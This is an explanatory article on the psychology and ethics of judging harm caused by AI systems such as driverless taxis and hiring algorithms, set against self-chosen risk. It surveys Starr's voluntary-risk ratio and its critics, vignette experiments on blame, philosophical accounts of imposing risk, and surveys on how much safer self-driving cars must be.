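# Why harm from AI and other created agents is judged more harshly than self-inflicted harm

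## What is being compared: who chose the risk and who caused the harm

Psychologists who study risk and moral judgement have long known that how people react to a harm depends on who chose the risk and who or what caused the harm, as well as on its size. Discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) usually combine the first two factors into the single claim that people forgive the harm they do to themselves but judge harm done by a machine harshly. The claim is meant to cover any created agent, meaning a system that people built and that acts without step-by-step human direction. In practice, that is nearly always an AI system, such as the software that drives a car or ranks job applicants.

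The claim combines two comparisons. The first is between voluntary and imposed risk. A risk is voluntary if the person exposed to it knowingly chose it and could have avoided it without giving up too much. It is imposed if someone else's decision exposes that person to it without their agreement. The second comparison is between a human and a machine that cause the same harm.

These comparisons have separate histories and separate evidence. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. Otway and Cohen (1975) reworked Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences* and judged the ratio speculative. Research on human and machine actors is much newer, and its results are mixed: in some studies people judge machines more harshly, and in others they judge humans more harshly.

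### One road death, told four ways

Four hypothetical crashes on a city street each kill one person, and the collisions could be much the same. In case (a), a speeding driver loses control and dies. In case (b), a speeding driver kills a pedestrian. In case (c), a driverless taxi crashes and kills the passenger who ordered it. In case (d), a driverless taxi kills a pedestrian.

| Case | Did the victim consent to the risk? | Did the victim have control? | Who or what was driving? | Who profits from the trip? |
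|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Speeding driver dies | Yes | Yes | A human, the victim | The driver |
| (b) Driver kills a pedestrian | No | Very little | A human, someone else | The driver |
| (c) Driverless taxi kills its passenger | Yes, by ordering the ride | None once the ride starts | A machine | The taxi company, and the passenger who wanted the ride |
| (d) Driverless taxi kills a pedestrian | No | Very little | A machine | The taxi company and any passenger |

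The everyday claim compares (a) with (d), and those two rows differ in every entry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate the speeding driver's own death at 2 on a ten-point scale of harshness and the death under the driverless taxi at 8. The six-point gap could come from the missing consent, the machine, the company's profit, or some mixture. Now suppose they also rate the death of a pedestrian whom a human driver kills. If that death also gets an 8, replacing the human with a machine has added nothing. If it gets a 3, the replacement accounts for five of the six points. The ratings for (a) and (d) would be the same either way, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to the machine.

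In case (a), the culprit and the victim are also the same person, so there is no surviving wrongdoer to be angry with. Part of people's mildness towards self-inflicted harm may come from this and have little to do with consent.

Other pairs are better, though none is perfect. Comparing (b) with (d) holds consent fixed and changes the driver, but it also replaces a private motorist with a company that earns a fare. A person who judges (d) more harshly may simply dislike the company. Comparing (c) with (d) keeps the machine and changes the consent. The best way to isolate the effect of the machine is to compare (c) with a case outside the table, in which a passenger dies in a taxi driven by a human. That passenger also chose the ride, had no control and paid a company.

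Consent can be partial, which the yes or no entries in the consent column don't show. Most people would call driving a voluntary risk, but Otway and Cohen list motor vehicles among the four points on Starr's "involuntary" curve, along with commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. That classification has some merit, because a person who needs a car to get to work has only partly chosen the danger of the road. The pedestrian in (d) also gave partial consent, having chosen to walk beside traffic but not beside cars driven by software.

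Real deaths seldom fit in one row. *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026) covers the death of a 71-year-old pedestrian hit on a California interstate in October 2026 by a Tesla reportedly running in its "Full Self-Driving" mode. A privately owned car that steers itself belongs somewhere between (b) and (d). CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) covers a death in Dallas in which one car struck a man and threw him against a driverless taxi in the opposite lane. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a human safety driver behind the wheel, as NBC Bay Area noted when it reported the first fatal crash involving a car with no driver at all, in January 2025.

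So far, there are few clear examples of (c) or (d) involving the robotaxi company Waymo. The law firm Reyes Law counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles up to August 2026 and notes that the records do not establish that a Waymo caused any of the deaths. Much of what researchers know about how people react to such cases therefore comes from hypothetical scenarios.

### Blame, tolerance and support for a rule

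"People are harder on machines" can mean at least three things, because researchers ask participants different questions. Some ask about blame for a specific past event. Others ask about risk tolerance, which is how much danger people will accept in return for a benefit. Still others ask about support for a rule, such as a ban, a safety standard or a legal duty.

Blame is the hardest of these to define. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) describes a long dispute among philosophers about what it is. T. M. Scanlon holds that blaming someone means changing one's relationship with them because of the attitudes they have shown, while P. F. Strawson treated blame as a set of emotional responses. Lima and colleagues let their participants understand the word in their own way, as earlier researchers had done, because supplying a definition would mainly have tested how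 well people could follow it. This is sensible, but two people who both answer "7 out of 10" may mean different things by blame.

Blame also differs from accountability, the duty to answer for a harm legally and morally. A human wrongdoer is often both blamed and held accountable, but a machine can only be blamed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that under American law on compensation for injury, an AI system cannot be a defendant or pay a victim, however much a juror blames it.

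Surveys from 2015 show that people's moral judgements can differ from their personal choices and from the rules they support. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports surveys of Americans about cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save a larger number of people on the road. In one survey, 376 people rated such a sacrifice about equally moral whether a human driver or an algorithm made it, with a median rating of 70 out of 100. They were more willing to have the law enforce these sacrifices for algorithms than for human drivers, although average agreement stayed below the midpoint of the scale throughout. Asking only the moral question would have missed this difference in how people treat humans and machines.

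In a further survey of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 without such a regulation and 21 with it. People admired the self-sacrificing car but, again, did not want one for themselves. People who approve of a sacrifice may still blame someone for a crash, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that these attitudes, recorded at the very start of a public debate, might not last. But the surveys do show that people's moral judgments don't predict which laws they support or which car they want for themselves.

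The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four American cities. The analysis counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The figure measures risk, which is relevant to how much driverless traffic a city should tolerate, but it doesn't show who was at fault in any particular collision.

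Public anger can also lead to demands for rules that aren't based on crash rates. In October 2025, a Waymo killed Kitkat, a well-loved neighbourhood cat in the Bay Area. One cat's death is almost no evidence of how dangerous the cars are, but KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* recounts that it prompted an outcry and calls for tighter regulation.

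That same month Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, predicted that the public would accept even a death caused by one of the company's cars, according to the Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. Futurism quotes Mawakana on the likelihood of such a death: "We don't say 'whether.' We say 'when.'" The prediction is about tolerance, and it could come true even if people blamed Waymo bitterly for every death, as long as they kept ordering its taxis.

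### How the experiments work

Most of the evidence comparing human and machine actors comes from vignette experiments. Participants read a short case and answer questions about it, and the researchers vary one detail, such as whether a person or a machine acted.

A vignette in *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to comparing (b) with (d). On a cold and windy day, a vehicle working for a supermarket chain swerves to avoid a car that has suddenly changed lanes, goes out of control and kills a pedestrian on the pavement. The vehicle has a human driver in one version and is fully automated in the other. The supermarket helps the comparison because it means a business is operating the vehicle in both versions.

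Each of the 259 participants, all in China, read only one version, which psychologists call a between-subjects design. Experimenters normally assign versions at random, so that the groups are similar on average and any difference in their answers can be attributed to the changed wording. In a within-subjects design, each person judges several versions. This cancels out differences between generous and severe judges, but participants can see what the experimenter is varying and may adjust their answers to look fair or consistent.

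Some experiments combine the two. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) had every participant rate both an AI and a human, while separate groups read different conditions. On average across those conditions, participants saw the AI as more of a cause than the human but blamed the two about equally, so it matters whether a study asked about cause or blame.

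Researchers compare results across different rating scales using an effect size, usually Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On a ten-point scale, Chu and colleagues found average blame of 6.73 in the machine version and 5.24 in the human version. The standard deviation was about 2.5 points, which gives a d of 0.59. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly picked reader of the machine version will assign more blame than a randomly picked reader of the human version about two times in three.

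Even a careful vignette can differ in more than one way. Chu and colleagues reused questions from an earlier experiment, which asked about "the driver" in the human version and about the automated driving system together with its manufacturer in the machine version. Some of the extra blame may therefore belong to the manufacturer. Participants also reported almost identical negative feelings about the two crashes (7.38 for the machine and 7.43 for the human), so a stronger emotional reaction probably didn't cause the extra blame in this experiment.

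### Too harsh on machines, or too lenient?

The supermarket crash is an example of what researchers call over-reaction to machines. The best-known evidence of under-reaction comes from hiring. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues had participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because its application screener, either a human-resources specialist or an algorithm, consistently gave them lower ratings. Among the 770 people in the analysis, outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when a human was responsible and 61 when an algorithm was (d = 0.42).

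An initial sample of 240 showed no statistically significant gap in outrage, and the team enlarged it after preregistering the plan to do so. That result would call for caution on its own, but five further experiments on race, age and gender discrimination all found less outrage at the algorithm, with effect sizes between 0.26 and 0.80.

Here, "over-reaction" means a stronger reaction than people have to a human who did the same thing, and "under-reaction" means a weaker one. Neither term implies how strong the reaction should be. Chu and colleagues call the extra blame a bias but allow that it might be justified, for instance because an advanced technology should meet a higher standard than a tired human, or because public pressure makes its developers improve it. It is equally possible that people judge the machine correctly and the human driver too leniently.

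Lima and colleagues contrast the muted response to discriminating algorithms with the vandalism of autonomous vehicles after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. However, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who discriminated in the same way. Bigman found the reverse with another team. The 2022 report is a conference poster, so it carries less weight than a full paper with published materials, but it does show that the subject of a vignette is not enough to predict whether people will judge a machine more harshly or more leniently.

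Driving studies split in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues contrast two experiments. In one, by Edmond Awad's group, people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human member. In the other, by Franklin and colleagues, people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. In the Awad group's experiment, the machine shared the car with a human who had also made a mistake, so participants had a person to blame.

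## Consent: why people accept more risk from what they choose

The comparison between chosen and imposed risk is the older of the two, and most accounts of it start from a single number in Starr's *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). Starr wanted to measure how much risk from technology the public tolerates. He assumed that American society had already found acceptable balances between benefit and risk by trial and error, so an analyst could infer them from accident records without asking anyone. This kind of estimate is called a revealed preference because it comes from what people and their society do, whereas an expressed preference comes from what people say in a survey or an experiment.

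### How Starr arrived at 1,000

Starr measured danger in expected deaths per hour of exposure so that he could compare activities as different as a sport and the use of electric power. In a hypothetical example, if 100,000 people each ski for 50 hours a year and five of them die skiing, the rate is one death per million hours. An analyst can compare this with the hourly rate for flying, even though far more people fly than ski.

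He then put a yearly money value on the benefit to the average person, using the amount a participant spent on a voluntary activity or the contribution an imposed one made to a person's income. The income estimates could be very rough. Otway and Cohen explain that he valued electricity by estimating how far national income might fall without it, and arrived at about $1,000 a year for each American, or almost a quarter of national income per head.

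Finally, he plotted risk against benefit and drew one curve for voluntary activities and another for imposed ones. Both seemed to follow the same rule:

accepted risk ∝ benefit³

Under this rule, people will accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Starr saw the same pattern in mining, where accident rates rose with roughly the third power of the hourly wage. His ratio of 1,000 comes entirely from the vertical gap between the two curves, with the voluntary curve about three orders of magnitude above the imposed one. The ratio applies to activities with equal benefits, so it does not mean that skiing is 1,000 times as dangerous as electricity.

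Starr also suggested that people use the risk of dying from disease as a psychological yardstick. If about one person in a hundred dies of disease each year, the rate is a little over one death per million person-hours. He noted that the risk of car travel had fallen over the decades and settled slightly below this level, by which time nearly everyone travelled by car.

The weak point in this argument is that it infers acceptance from accident records, which show only that people lived with a danger. For a chosen activity, that is fair evidence that they agreed to it. But residents who breathe a smelter's fumes for thirty years are also counted as accepting them, even if they never knew about the fumes or fought them and lost. Starr acknowledged part of this difficulty, warning that authorities or dogma could influence how the public accepts involuntary risks.

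### Refitting the curves

Otway and Cohen reworked these data, using a computer to find the best-fitting curves. For voluntary activities, risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8. The imposed activities were harder to fit because one of the four points on that curve, natural hazards, had no benefit value, and Starr had placed it arbitrarily along the benefit axis. With that point removed, the other three showed risk rising with benefit to roughly the sixth power.

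These exponents undermine the ratio as well as the cube rule. Two curves with the same exponent stay the same proportion apart, so a single ratio can describe the gap between them. With exponents of 1.8 and 6, the gap depends on the benefit:

voluntary risk ÷ imposed risk ∝ benefit^1.8 ÷ benefit^6 = benefit^−4.2

If people tolerate 1,000 times as much voluntary risk as imposed risk at one level of benefit, that ratio falls to about 54 when the benefit doubles. The curves cross at a little over five times the original benefit, and beyond that people would seem to tolerate more imposed risk than voluntary risk. Otway and Cohen's fitted curves do cross, which explains their doubts about the ratio.

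The sixth power isn't reliable either, because three points can't support a general law. Otway and Cohen said the data did not really justify fitting curves by computer, since moving a single point could change the curves greatly. They ran the fits only as an impartial test of the cube rule.

Their electricity example shows how far a point could move. Dividing the gross product of the American electricity, gas and sanitary industries by the population gives a benefit of about $100 a head, a tenth of the original estimate. They did not claim that either figure was right. But if acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold change in benefit means a thousandfold change in acceptable risk. The choice between two defensible ways to value electricity can therefore change the acceptable risk by as much as the whole supposed difference between chosen and imposed risk.

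The mining evidence was also weak. A miner's wage mostly pays for the work, and only a small part compensates for the danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour, their estimate of the basic wage for coal mining in 1967, the cubic relationship became almost a straight line. Larger mines also tended to pay more and have fewer accidents, the opposite of what a danger premium would produce. Connolly and Mazur had already added other mining industries and states to the data in 1971 and concluded that they could not justify inferring any general relationship.

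As for the yardstick of disease, people may have started using cars for reasons unrelated to safety. While car travel grew about sevenfold, inflation-adjusted disposable income per person grew about fourfold, so many more people could afford a car.

Otway and Cohen objected to Starr's ratio of 1,000, but they still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure were important in how people accept risk. They also pointed out that Starr had hedged his results and that later writers had often dropped the hedges. The ratio has remained in use for a long time, although it depends on few data points.

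### Asking people directly

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked people directly what risks they would accept. Their 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and included members' husbands. They judged 30 activities and technologies, among them skiing, smoking, handguns, vaccinations and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber later repeated the procedure and describe it in detail in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

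One group rated each item's risk of death, and another rated its total benefit to society. Participants gave the lowest item a 10 and scaled the others from there, so an item with a risk rating of 200 was seen as 20 times as risky as the least risky item. Everyone then judged whether each item's current risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. Dividing the perceived risk by this factor gives the acceptable risk. If a technology has a perceived risk of 50 and ought to be five times safer, its acceptable risk is 10.

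Half of the judgements in 1978 were that an item should be safer, and only 40% were that its risk was about right. Starr's method assumes that society has already struck an acceptable balance, but these participants thought otherwise. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that later surveys repeatedly found the same dissatisfaction.

The 1978 study gave some support to Starr's claim about benefit. Acceptable risk rose with perceived benefit, with a correlation of 0.42 among people who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits. Benefit therefore accounted for about 18% and 10% of the variation in acceptable risk, too little to treat the relationship as a law.

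To find out what else mattered, the team had participants rate every item on nine seven-point scales. The first measured how voluntarily people take on the risk. Others covered how soon the harm would come, how well scientists and the people exposed understand the risk, how far personal skill can prevent the harm, and how new the risk is. The last three covered whether the risk kills people one at a time or in large numbers, how likely a mishap is to be fatal, and whether people can think about the risk calmly or feel dread "on the level of a gut reaction".

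Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the team used factor analysis, a method that looks for a few dimensions underlying many correlated measurements. Two dimensions, which researchers later named "unknown risk" and "dread risk", accounted for 80% of the variation. A scale's loading, which runs from −1 to 1, shows how closely it follows a dimension. Voluntariness had a loading of 0.89 on unknown risk and 0.03 on dread risk. The League's members thus tended to see involuntary risks as new and poorly understood, but their ratings of voluntariness were almost unrelated to dread risk, which mostly reflected how deadly a mishap would be.

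### How much was left for voluntariness to explain

Voluntariness had almost no relationship with how risky people thought an activity was. The correlation in 1978 was 0.08, against 0.64 for dread. In *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 article on the same 30 items, four measures predicted the risk judgements of League members and students almost perfectly, which left very little for voluntariness to explain. The four were ratings of dread, ratings of lethality, and the numbers of deaths people expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

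The evidence on acceptable risk, which is closer to what Starr was studying, is harder to interpret. Fischhoff and colleagues predicted acceptable risk fairly well from benefit and the two dimensions. But each dimension combines several characteristics, so if people accept less of an "unknown" risk, the reason might be that it is involuntary, that it is new, or that nobody understands it. Slovic and colleagues concluded that voluntariness, which Starr had treated as the key, was one of several factors affecting which risks people accept, along with familiarity, control, fairness, knowledge and the potential for catastrophe.

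Nuclear power shows why these qualities are hard to separate. According to *Rating the Risks*, participants put it at or near the undesirable end of every scale: involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the following year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. Someone who expects so many deaths has ample reason to object to a reactor, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole objection to the lack of consent.

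Slovic and colleagues also found that the higher a hazard scored on the dread dimension, the more people wanted its risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they wanted. Experts, by contrast, mostly judged risk by expected deaths a year. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, and experts expected it to cause few if any later cancers, but it badly damaged the American nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggested that people treat such an accident as a warning of worse to come.

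### The same questions in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber put the same 30 items to Americans recruited online in August 2013 and analysed 75 people's answers. People's ranking of the risks had barely changed in 35 years, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two studies. The same two dimensions also reappeared, but the loading of voluntariness on dread risk had risen from 0.03 to 0.65, while its loading on unknown risk had fallen from 0.89 to 0.64. So people in 2013 tended to see involuntary risks as dreadful as well as unfamiliar.

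Voluntariness now also helped to predict perceived risk. With the other eight scales held constant, perceived risk rose by 10.2 points for each step towards "involuntary" on the seven-point scale. Nuclear power and skiing were three and a half steps apart, so by this estimate the difference in voluntariness alone accounted for about 36 points, on a measure where the highest average rating was 77.

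That estimate may be unreliable, because the model fits nine overlapping characteristics to only 30 items. People who saw a risk as involuntary usually saw it as uncontrollable too (the correlation was 0.80), which makes the two effects hard to separate and can produce strange results. For example, in this model each step of greater personal control made an activity seem 14.7 points riskier. If that seems psychologically implausible, the figure for voluntariness may be wrong too.

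Most of the 2013 findings concern how risky an activity seems. The replication gives much less support to the idea that people accept more risk when they consent to it. The table shows average ratings for nine of the items. The two risk columns come from the 33 participants who rated risks.

| Activity | Voluntariness (1 = voluntary, 7 = involuntary) | Perceived benefit | Perceived risk | Acceptable risk |
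|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 1.57 | 21 | 29 | 2.4 |
| Alcoholic drinks | 1.59 | 20 | 39 | 39.1 |
| Mountain climbing | 1.61 | 21 | 42 | 18.1 |
| Smoking | 1.66 | 13 | 56 | 59.0 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.88 | 51 | 34 | 46.4 |
| Motor vehicles | 3.04 | 60 | 50 | 6.3 |
| Electric power | 4.24 | 86 | 33 | 30.6 |
| Pesticides | 4.57 | 32 | 31 | 44.5 |
| Nuclear power | 5.08 | 58 | 64 | 25.5 |

Smoking fits the theory that people accept more risk from what they choose, but skiing contradicts it. Across all 30 items, the six that participants rated most voluntary had an average acceptable risk of about 31, which is 1.2 times the average of about 26 for the six they rated least voluntary.

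The ratio of 1.2 is not directly comparable to Starr's 1,000, because these participants judged a technology's total danger to society, while Starr counted deaths per hour of exposure. The rating scale also compresses large differences. Average ratings ran from 17 to 77, so a ratio of 1,000 could not appear. Still, people accepted slightly more risk from the six most voluntary items even though they saw more than twice as much benefit in the six least voluntary, which is modest support for a preference for chosen risk.

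Benefit did not predict acceptable risk in 2013. Both correlations were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the 2013 results did not repeat the limited support for Starr found in the League's answers. The two dimensions together explained about a fifth of the variation in acceptable risk, and only unknown risk contributed to a statistically significant degree.

The voluntariness ratings also cast doubt on Starr's involuntary curve, because participants in 2013 rated motor vehicles and commercial aviation on the voluntary side of the scale's midpoint. That leaves electric power as the only activity on the curve that they rated as involuntary and that has a benefit value, and a single point is not enough to define a curve.

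People may disagree in ways that averages don't show. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1983 analysis by Tiemann and Tiemann that sorted respondents into four types. Some thought mainly about benefits and some mainly about risks. A third type thought riskier activities were more beneficial, and the last saw beneficial activities as safe and risky ones as useless. Consent may matter a great deal to some of these people and very little to others.

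### What a life is worth, by cause of death

Economists have tested this differently, by asking how much more people would pay to prevent one kind of death than another. If consent mattered as much as Starr's ratio suggests, people should pay far more to save someone from an imposed danger than from a chosen one.

People generally don't accept more risk from what they choose. Susan Chilton and colleagues, in *Public Perceptions of Risk and Preference-Based Values of Safety* (2002), asked people in Britain to weigh deaths on the railways and in fires against deaths on the roads. They placed similar values on preventing each kind of death, even though rail passengers have much less control than drivers and a rail crash can kill many people at once. Maureen Cropper and Uma Subramanian, in *Public Choices between Lifesaving Programs* (1995), had Americans choose between public health and environmental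 programmes that would save different numbers of lives. Both the nature of the risk and the number of lives saved influenced their choices, and most people would choose a less appealing programme if it saved modestly more lives.

These results are compatible with very large differences in the risks people live with. Even if people valued a climber's life and a factory neighbour's life equally, and a regulator reduced both risks until further reductions were no longer worthwhile, climbing would still be far more dangerous. A filter on the chimney may protect the neighbour, but the only sure way to protect the climber is to close the mountain, which would also remove the benefit of climbing. Someone using Starr's method would attribute the remaining gap to a preference about consent, when it comes from what must be given up to reduce each risk.

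Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates dangers at work and from industry, tolerates more risk for workers than for the public. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it suggested limits on the yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom an industry imposes a risk in the wider interest of society. Below these limits, employers must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and the regulator regards a risk of about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for both groups.

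The two limits differ by a factor of 10. But Starr measured risk per hour, and a worker spends fewer hours near the danger than someone who lives beside the plant. If the worker is exposed for 1,800 hours a year and the neighbour for all 8,760, the limits come to about 560 and 11 deaths per billion hours. The hourly ratio is nearly 50, which is large but about a twentieth of Starr's.

Neither figure measures consent alone. Workers are paid and trained to deal with the danger, and some would leave if they could find another job. Officials also set the limits as ceilings, and they may want a wider margin for the public because it includes children and people who are ill. The same document values preventing a cancer death at twice as much as preventing a road death, and it allows no premium for other causes of death. The cancer premium reflects dread and applies whether or not the victim consented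 to the risk.

### What "voluntary" may stand for

In *Bad Deaths* (1997), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein questioned whether voluntariness is a separate consideration. He argued that no sharp line divides voluntary risks from involuntary ones, and that people who call a risk involuntary usually have something more specific in mind. They may mean that those exposed don't know about the danger, or would find it too difficult or expensive to avoid. Their judgment may also depend on whether they approve of the activity. A person who thinks skydiving is frivolous will readily say that skydivers chose their fate, but will hesitate to say the same of a firefighter who chose an equally dangerous job.

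Most people would say that smog is imposed on a city's residents, even though in one sense they chose it by not moving away, because leaving means giving up a job, a home and friends. It is similarly unclear how far the passenger in a driverless taxi has chosen the risk. The passenger ordered the ride, but probably knows little about how the software fails, and may live in a place with no late bus. A pedestrian could avoid the taxi only by staying off the streets. On Sunstein's account, the passenger and the pedestrian differ mainly in how hard the risk is to avoid, and the difference would narrow if the passenger had no other way home.

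Calling a risk "involuntary" doesn't explain why people object to it, and the right response depends on the reason. If people lack information, the government can supply it. If the risk is too difficult or expensive to avoid, the government can provide an alternative or spend more on reducing the danger. If people object because they disapprove of the activity, the public should debate its merits openly.

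Fox-Glassman and Weber's survey data fit part of this account. Participants tended to think that people exposed to an involuntary risk understood it poorly (correlation 0.64). There is less evidence of approval. Participants rated smoking lowest in benefit of all 30 items but gave it the second-highest acceptable risk, so they tolerated an activity in which they saw little value. They may have thought that smokers were entitled to make a bad choice, which is a view about consent itself.

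Sunstein's three factors also leave out whether anyone asked the person at risk for permission. Suppose a man tells his neighbour that he will test home-made explosives in his garden on Saturday evening, and offers to pay for the neighbour's cinema ticket. The neighbour is fully informed, can leave for the evening at no cost, and might even share the man's interest in chemistry. The neighbour could still reasonably object that the man had no right to make the house next door unsafe without asking.

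### Whether imposing a risk is itself a wrong

Philosophers have tried to explain that objection. A standard example is a person who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger. The chamber is empty, and the stranger wakes up unhurt and never finds out. Almost everyone agrees that the player still wronged the stranger by gambling with someone else's life. If that is right, the wrong must consist in something other than injury.

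It is difficult to condemn the roulette player without condemning everyone else. In *Imposing Risks* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson pointed out that a person who lights a gas stove exposes the neighbours to a very small risk of death from an explosion, yet nobody thinks the cook needs their permission. Anyone who excuses the stove because its risk is too small to count has to say how large a risk must be before it counts, and many negligible risks from different people can add up to a serious one.

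Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff survey attempts to explain when people may impose risks on others in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012). If everyone has a strict right against any risk they have not agreed to, one objector can forbid a road, a power line or a neighbour's stove, and ordinary life becomes impossible. If the only test is whether total benefits exceed total expected harms, a company may endanger a few people for the profit or convenience of many others, without asking or compensating the people at risk. Both positions are hard to accept, and most of the work in this field looks for a position between them.

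In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others, but that other considerations can override this right. Exposing a person to risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. By this criterion, a cook may light a stove despite the fire risk to the neighbours, because they have stoves too and everyone is better off being able to cook. Playing Russian roulette with someone else's life fails the criterion because the victim gains nothing from it.

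Hansson and Sunstein are partly answering different questions. Sunstein asks how a government should spend money on safety. For that purpose, most of what matters may be what people know about a risk and how hard it is to avoid. Hansson asks what one person may do to another. A regulator can therefore follow Sunstein in valuing all deaths about equally and still accept that a company owes something to the people it endangers. The philosophical argument doesn't support a ratio of 1,000, or any other ratio, because it concerns who is entitled to decide, and people can be entitled to refuse even a very small risk.

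Slovic and colleagues report that two critics of the early surveys, Otway and Thomas (1982), argued that disputes about technological risk were really about the legitimacy of the institutions making the decisions, and about who received the benefits and who the hazards. Slovic and colleagues called this view cynical. But if it is even partly right, a company can't answer a complaint about consent by publishing better accident figures.

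Whether the driverless taxi passes Hansson's test for its risk to pedestrians depends on facts about the whole system. If the taxis make the streets safer for pedestrians, they share in the benefit and the company has a reasonable defence, even though it did not ask each of them for consent. The defence is weaker if passengers and shareholders get the savings while people crossing the road face more danger, or if the software is tested in one neighbourhood for the later benefit of others. A lower crash rate across a city would not be enough to pass the test, because some people can become less safe even as the average improves.

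## Control: how much safer a machine must be

A passenger who orders a driverless taxi has more or less consented to the ride, but can't steer or brake. Several research teams have tried to measure how much extra safety people want before they let a machine drive. Their estimates range from slightly safer than a careful human to a hundred times safer than today's roads, and much of that variation comes from how the researchers asked the question.

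### The driver people have in mind

People who consider letting a car drive itself often compare it with their own driving, which they tend to rate highly. In 1981 the psychologist Ola Svenson asked 161 people in Sweden and the United States how their driving compared with the other participants'. Of those who rated their safety, 88% of the Americans and 77% of the Swedes put themselves in the safer half. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues repeated the study with 1,203 American drivers in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* (2023). On the scale closest to Svenson's, 93% claimed to be safer than the median driver, and half placed themselves among the safest 30%.

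Psychologists call this the better-than-average effect. Most drivers can be better than the average. If nine out of ten drivers never crash and the tenth crashes ten times, the average is one crash each, and nine of them do better than that. But only half can be safer than the median driver, so many of the people in these studies must be wrong, though the surveys don't show which ones.

A driver who really is much safer than average has good reason to demand the same of a self-driving car. Suppose the average driver's yearly crash risk is 100 on some scale and a careful driver's is 40. A car that is 10% safer than the average driver has a risk of 90, so the careful driver would more than double their risk by switching to it. Most people believe they are in the careful driver's position.

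Nees (2019) found in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?* that American drivers' demands match this belief. Most wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they thought they were themselves before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one, or allow such cars on public roads. The last demand is harder to justify than the other two. A neighbour's self-driving car replaces the neighbour's driving, and these drivers mostly think that other people drive worse than they do, so they should accept a lower standard for other people's cars than for their own.

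### Does overconfidence cause the demand?

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) measured both the belief and the demand in three studies. In the first, 1,745 Americans stated the lowest level of safety at which they would accept a ride from a company such as Uber. Half answered for a self-driving car and half for a human driver whose safety record the company had published. Participants expressed safety as the share of an average driver's accidents that the car or driver would avoid. Avoiding 50% means being twice as safe as average, 75% four times as safe, and 90% ten times as safe.

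Only 11% of participants would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The median participant also thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, which implies that they considered themselves about three times as safe as average. People were much less willing to accept a car if they rated themselves as safer than it, and this comparison predicted their answers better than age or gender did.

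The scale in this study did not let participants rate themselves as worse than average drivers, so a second survey of 896 people used percentile ranks. The median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers, and self-ratings were again linked to how safe participants demanded the car be. However, the instructions were confusing because they explained safety in terms of a driver's lifetime risk of dying in a crash, then asked for a rank among drivers. A car that is safer than 75% of drivers does not necessarily have 75% fewer crashes.

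A correlation of this kind is weak evidence of a cause in any case. Participants gave both answers on sliders from 0 to 100, and someone who tends to choose high numbers will do so on both. In the third study, which was a better test, the team taught half of the 1,925 online participants about the better-than-average effect, using driving as one of the examples. Those participants' average self-rating fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They then asked for less safety from human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Overconfidence may explain part of the safety people demand from human drivers, but it probably isn't why they demand so much from machines.

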